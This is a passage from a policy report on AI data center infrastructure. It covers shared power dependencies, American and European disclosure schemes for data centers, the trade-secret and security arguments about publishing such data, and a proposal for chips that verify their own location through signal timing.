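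Measured AI reports in *xAI's Colossus Cluster* that two of the company's three data centers around Memphis run entirely on one gas plant in Mississippi. A failure at that plant could stop both, while the third has a grid connection. The Abilene campus is connected to the ERCOT grid, and according to Cleanview, permits also show an initial 360 MW of gas turbines on site. That is about a third of what the campus needs at full capacity, so the turbines might keep part of it running during a grid failure if the site can operate separately from the grid.

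Behind-the-meter power can also make sites look more independent than they are. If five campuses in Texas each built a gas plant, a table by grid operator could list five separate supplies, and the Herfindahl index would fall. But the plants might all get their gas from the same pipeline. Xie and colleagues project that natural gas will supply about 90% of the behind-the-meter electricity at American AI sites in 2030. Similarly, a campus with full power is of little use to customers if a construction crew cuts the only fiber-optic cables that connect it to them.

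Political decisions have their own boundaries. The Texas pause works through ERCOT, so it covers ERCOT's grid, while Mississippi handles air permits for turbines in Southaven. A local ban may affect a single town, such as Lordstown, Ohio, which has banned future data centers, according to Epoch AI. An analyst should therefore choose the event first, then group sites by what it would affect.

Most of the data needed to assess physical failures are missing. None of the public datasets records which substations, gas pipelines and fiber routes each site depends on. Satellite images often show the substation beside a campus, but not which distant transmission lines or transformers the campus shares with its neighbors.

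## What must data center operators disclose to governments?

Operators have to disclose very little about AI compute. The United States has no mandatory national survey of data centers' electricity use, although its energy statistics agency proposed an annual survey in November 2026. The European Union requires annual reports, but these do not include the number of AI chips. New American rules should give agencies and grid operators better figures on power, mostly without publishing figures for individual sites.

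### The American surveys

In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Department of Energy's statistics agency, launched three voluntary pilot surveys. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) listed the survey topics, which include annual electricity use, on-site generation, type of data center, floor area, power usage effectiveness (PUE), cooling and "server metrics". To save companies work, EIA asks about only some of these topics in each location.

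The pilots will probably add little to the map. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) points out that each company has to report on only one data center. Even if all 196 companies took part, EIA might learn about only 196 sites. If a company could choose which site to report, it might report an ordinary one instead of its AI campus. EIA planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by September 30, but Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) had found no published results by late November.

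EIA had reason to start with volunteers because it had used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency mines in 2024 and halted the survey after two mining companies sued. The companies called the survey rushed and invasive, Kearney reported for Reuters.

The survey that EIA proposed on November 27, Form EIA-872, is much broader. It would cover every US data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, including many small sites missing from Epoch AI's database, which usually includes only sites of about 100 MW or more. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year and estimates that each would take almost nine hours and cost about $830.

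The expected number of responses seems low, since Allianz Trade counts 5,427 American data centers. Some of those must be smaller than 1 MW, and EIA may expect one response for a whole campus. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the definition includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. If neither reason explains the gap, EIA may have underestimated how many sites it needs to reach.

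Voltgrid News notes that the proposal doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer them. EIA would publish only aggregate statistics, but if it grouped them by site size, they would show how much American capacity is at sites between 1 and 100 MW. That would replace some of the guesswork about the sites missing from Epoch AI's list. But the total would include ordinary cloud computing unless EIA asked about AI separately.

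The results would also be somewhat out of date. The 2027 survey would collect data for 2026, and the world's AI compute has been growing 2.6-fold a year. Results published at the end of 2027 would describe a time when the world had less than half as much AI compute.

A federal confidentiality law allows EIA to use the survey answers only for statistics. EIA could not, for example, pass one site's figures to officials investigating chip smuggling. The survey would therefore help researchers measure the industry, but the government could not use it as a register for regulating AI compute.

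### Reports from utilities and grid operators

Electric utilities will also provide data. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reports that Congress approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on December 1, 2026. President Trump has since signed it. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) says that utilities will have to report separately the electricity they sell to data centers. 商傳媒 reports that EIA will have to revise Form 861, its survey of electric utilities, to include computing sites.

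Utility figures would be harder for a data center company to avoid than a voluntary survey, because the utility already has the meter readings. They would also make state estimates more reliable. One such estimate, Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026), puts data centers' current share of the state's electricity use at about 23% and attributes 96% of the growth in its power sales since 2020 to them.

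Electricity sales figures will exclude behind-the-meter power, so they would show only a small part of what Colossus 2 uses. The error would be largest in places such as Memphis and West Texas, where the biggest new campuses have gas turbines.

A follow-up bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide communications services from paying for some grid upgrades. Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, reports that the Senate passed it on December 3 and that the House was likely to vote on it on December 8. The environmental law group Earthjustice warns that the wording might cover all cloud services, and AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude. A reporting rule that used the same wording for an exemption could miss most AI compute.

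PJM, whose grid supplies New Carlisle, Prometheus and Northern Virginia, is setting up a registry of large power users. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, reported in July that the plan could cut power to large users in 13 states during shortages. Federal regulators have since approved a rule that utilities report customers of 50 MW or more to the registry, according to 商傳媒.

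PJM would have to know where a customer connects to the grid to cut its power. The registry could therefore contain some information that public datasets lack, such as which campuses depend on the same substation. If PJM treats this information as ERCOT treats its connection queue, outsiders will see only totals. The Texas audit is also collecting contracts with the companies that will use the power, but it is a one-time exercise.

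Other proposals would make more information public. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes the Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced in late October. EIA would have to publish information on existing and proposed data centers, and operators would have to disclose who owns each one and how much energy and water it uses. Companies that withheld information could be fined up to $1 million a day. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the bill will probably have to be reintroduced in the next one.

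Some state bills also call for reports on individual sites. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes a Pennsylvania bill that would require every data center to report its energy and water use each year. Another bill would make developers notify a state department before they apply for approval. That notice could reveal a planned campus earlier than an air permit, but only if the state published it.

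### The European scheme

Since 2024, the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year, with exceptions for defense and civil protection. That threshold is half the one EIA has proposed. The reports go into a European database and include the site's municipality, owner, operator, floor area, installed IT power, electricity use, water use and reuse of waste heat.

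Operators also report the computing capacity of their servers, but the measure was designed for general-purpose machines and can't be converted to H100e. The scheme doesn't require colocation companies to name their tenants, so even officials with access to the database can't tell from it which sites serve a particular AI developer. The rules adopted in 2024 keep each site's figures confidential and provide for publishing national and EU totals.

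"Not listed" in this comparison means that published descriptions of a scheme don't mention the item:

| Scheme | Location | Power | AI chips | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA pilots | Site | Annual use | Possibly, under "server metrics" | Operator | Not listed |
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Site | Annual use | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Utility sales under BAAJA | Utility | Electricity sold | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
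| PJM registry | Utility or grid connection | Loads of 50 MW or more | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| EU scheme | Municipality | IT capacity and annual use | No | Yes | No |
| Data Center Oversight Act (bill) | Site | Energy use | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |

All six would improve maps of data center power much more than maps of chips. For example, an analyst with access to the European database could do without Epoch AI's cooling model but would still have to guess the chip type.

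### The case for more disclosure

Most arguments for disclosure are about the electricity grid. In *Information Is Power*, a June 2026 report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maksimov argues that data centers have created an information gap like the one during the 1973 oil embargo. The US government then depended on voluntary reports from energy companies, and neither officials nor the public knew how severe the shortage was. Congress responded by creating the agencies that became the Energy Information Administration (EIA). Maksimov argues that voluntary surveys won't close today's gap.

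On May 4, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued a highest-level alert about data centers. The first action it urged grid companies to take was to collect detailed information about computing loads, because many data centers can stop drawing power at the same moment and endanger the grid. In Virginia, a voltage disturbance caused 60 data centers to switch to their own generators, and grid operators had to cut power plant output quickly to avoid wider outages. Such events in the eastern United States and Texas have each removed about 1,500 MW of demand, more than the IT power of Colossus 2.

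Grid engineers can simulate such events before a site connects, but they need to know how its equipment will react. After an event, they often have recordings only from somewhere near the data center. AI training makes the problem harder because it can make a site's demand rise or fall sharply in less than a second, while inference (running finished models to answer users' requests) produces a steadier load. Maksimov therefore wants AI data centers to report training and inference separately, a distinction that no public map makes.

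Companies rarely disclose the electricity use of their AI hardware in their own reports. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 major operators in which only Google had done so. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported data centers separately from the rest of the company. A company-wide figure for Amazon, for instance, may combine AI chips with warehouses and grocery stores.

Even the federal government's forecasts depend on indirect evidence. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centers could use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. The estimate starts from expected shipments of IT equipment and models how much power that equipment will draw. Epoch AI's world total also starts from sales, so both estimates could be wrong in similar ways about chips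 that sit in storage. Meter readings would provide a check on both estimates.

Maksimov wants Congress to make the EIA survey mandatory and wants NERC to apply its standards to large data centers, which would then have to supply technical models and operating data. NERC has since proposed standards for computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to 商傳媒.

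The grid argument is strong, but it mostly supports reporting to agencies and grid operators. Engineers at PJM need to know how a campus will react to a voltage drop, but making that information public would not help them much. Maksimov herself suggests that EIA anonymize and aggregate the data before release. A public register needs other justifications, such as letting residents see what a data center uses or letting researchers check claims about who has the most compute.

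### Trade secrets and attackers

Companies object that their electricity use and equipment are proprietary. The concern is reasonable, because a competitor who knows a site's power and chip type can estimate its compute fairly well. A competitor could also use monthly figures to see when a new cluster started and how busy it was. An annual total would reveal less, and for a large campus it might add little to what competitors can already estimate from satellite images.

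Publishing only totals protects these secrets, but least well where compute is most concentrated. If EIA published a total for Tennessee, Colossus would account for so much of it that a competitor could subtract an estimate for the other sites and get close to the figure the company reported. Statistical agencies usually withhold such totals. EIA could instead publish the five largest sites' share of national capacity without naming them. That share is one of the main unknowns about concentration, and no public dataset reliably provides it.

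The security objection is that a public list of exact locations would help someone plan an attack. But the addresses of the largest campuses are already public, so leaving Colossus 2's address out of a government register, for example, would not protect anyone. Satellite images and permits also show much of the equipment at these campuses.

The objection is stronger for information that images don't show. A list of the power lines, gas pipelines and fiber routes that each campus depends on would show an attacker which equipment matters most. The objection is also stronger for small sites in ordinary commercial buildings, since outsiders may not know they contain AI chips.

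Confidential reporting to an agency is a reasonable answer for both. The agency could study shared weak points and publish totals, while protecting the detailed records like other sensitive infrastructure data. But researchers could not check those records for mistakes the way they can check Epoch AI's public records, and a central database of weak points would itself be worth stealing.

### Chips that report their own location

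A register of buildings can miss a site that nobody declares. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer to track the chips. They expect covert data centers to be hard to detect, whereas the supply of AI chips is easier to monitor because few companies make them. One of their two methods is to have inspectors count the chips on site and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Governments could start inspections immediately, but only in countries that let the inspectors in.

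The other method is for the chip to prove roughly where it is. Each chip would contain a secret key, and the check would work like this:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

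Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. It is probably much closer, because light in fiber-optic cable travels at about two thirds of that speed, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is.

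If a company claims that its chips are in Johor but they are really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, their reply to a server in Johor would take at least 17 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply would rule out Shenzhen, because it would mean the chips are within 1,500 km of the server. It would not prove that they are in Malaysia, since Singapore and Ho Chi Minh City are also within that distance. Measurements from several servers narrow the area, because the chips have to be within range of all of them.

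Every extra millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the maximum possible distance. The method can therefore distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Johor from Singapore, or the Memphis side of a campus from the Mississippi side. That would often be enough to map national shares. It would be especially useful for Malaysia, where trade records suggest that some chips continue to China. Because the method is imprecise, it could also confirm the country without revealing the address.

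The method's weak point is the key that signs the replies. If someone extracted it from a chip in China, a computer in Johor could sign in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart therefore think the method probably requires better protection against tampering than current chips have, particularly against a government with plenty of money and expertise.

They also expect the feature to require newly made chips or an extra processor beside existing ones. The share of compute with the feature could still rise fast, because total compute is growing so quickly. If every new chip had the feature and the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, those chips would provide about 62% of the world's AI compute after one year and 85% after two. The actual share would be lower, since a US requirement would not reach Huawei's chips.

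The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips within six months of becoming law. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that customers could use to monitor their GPUs. The software can estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. A data center company could use it to show that its chips are where they should be, but a smuggler could choose not to install it. To find smuggled chips this way, a government would have to require the checks and investigate missing replies.
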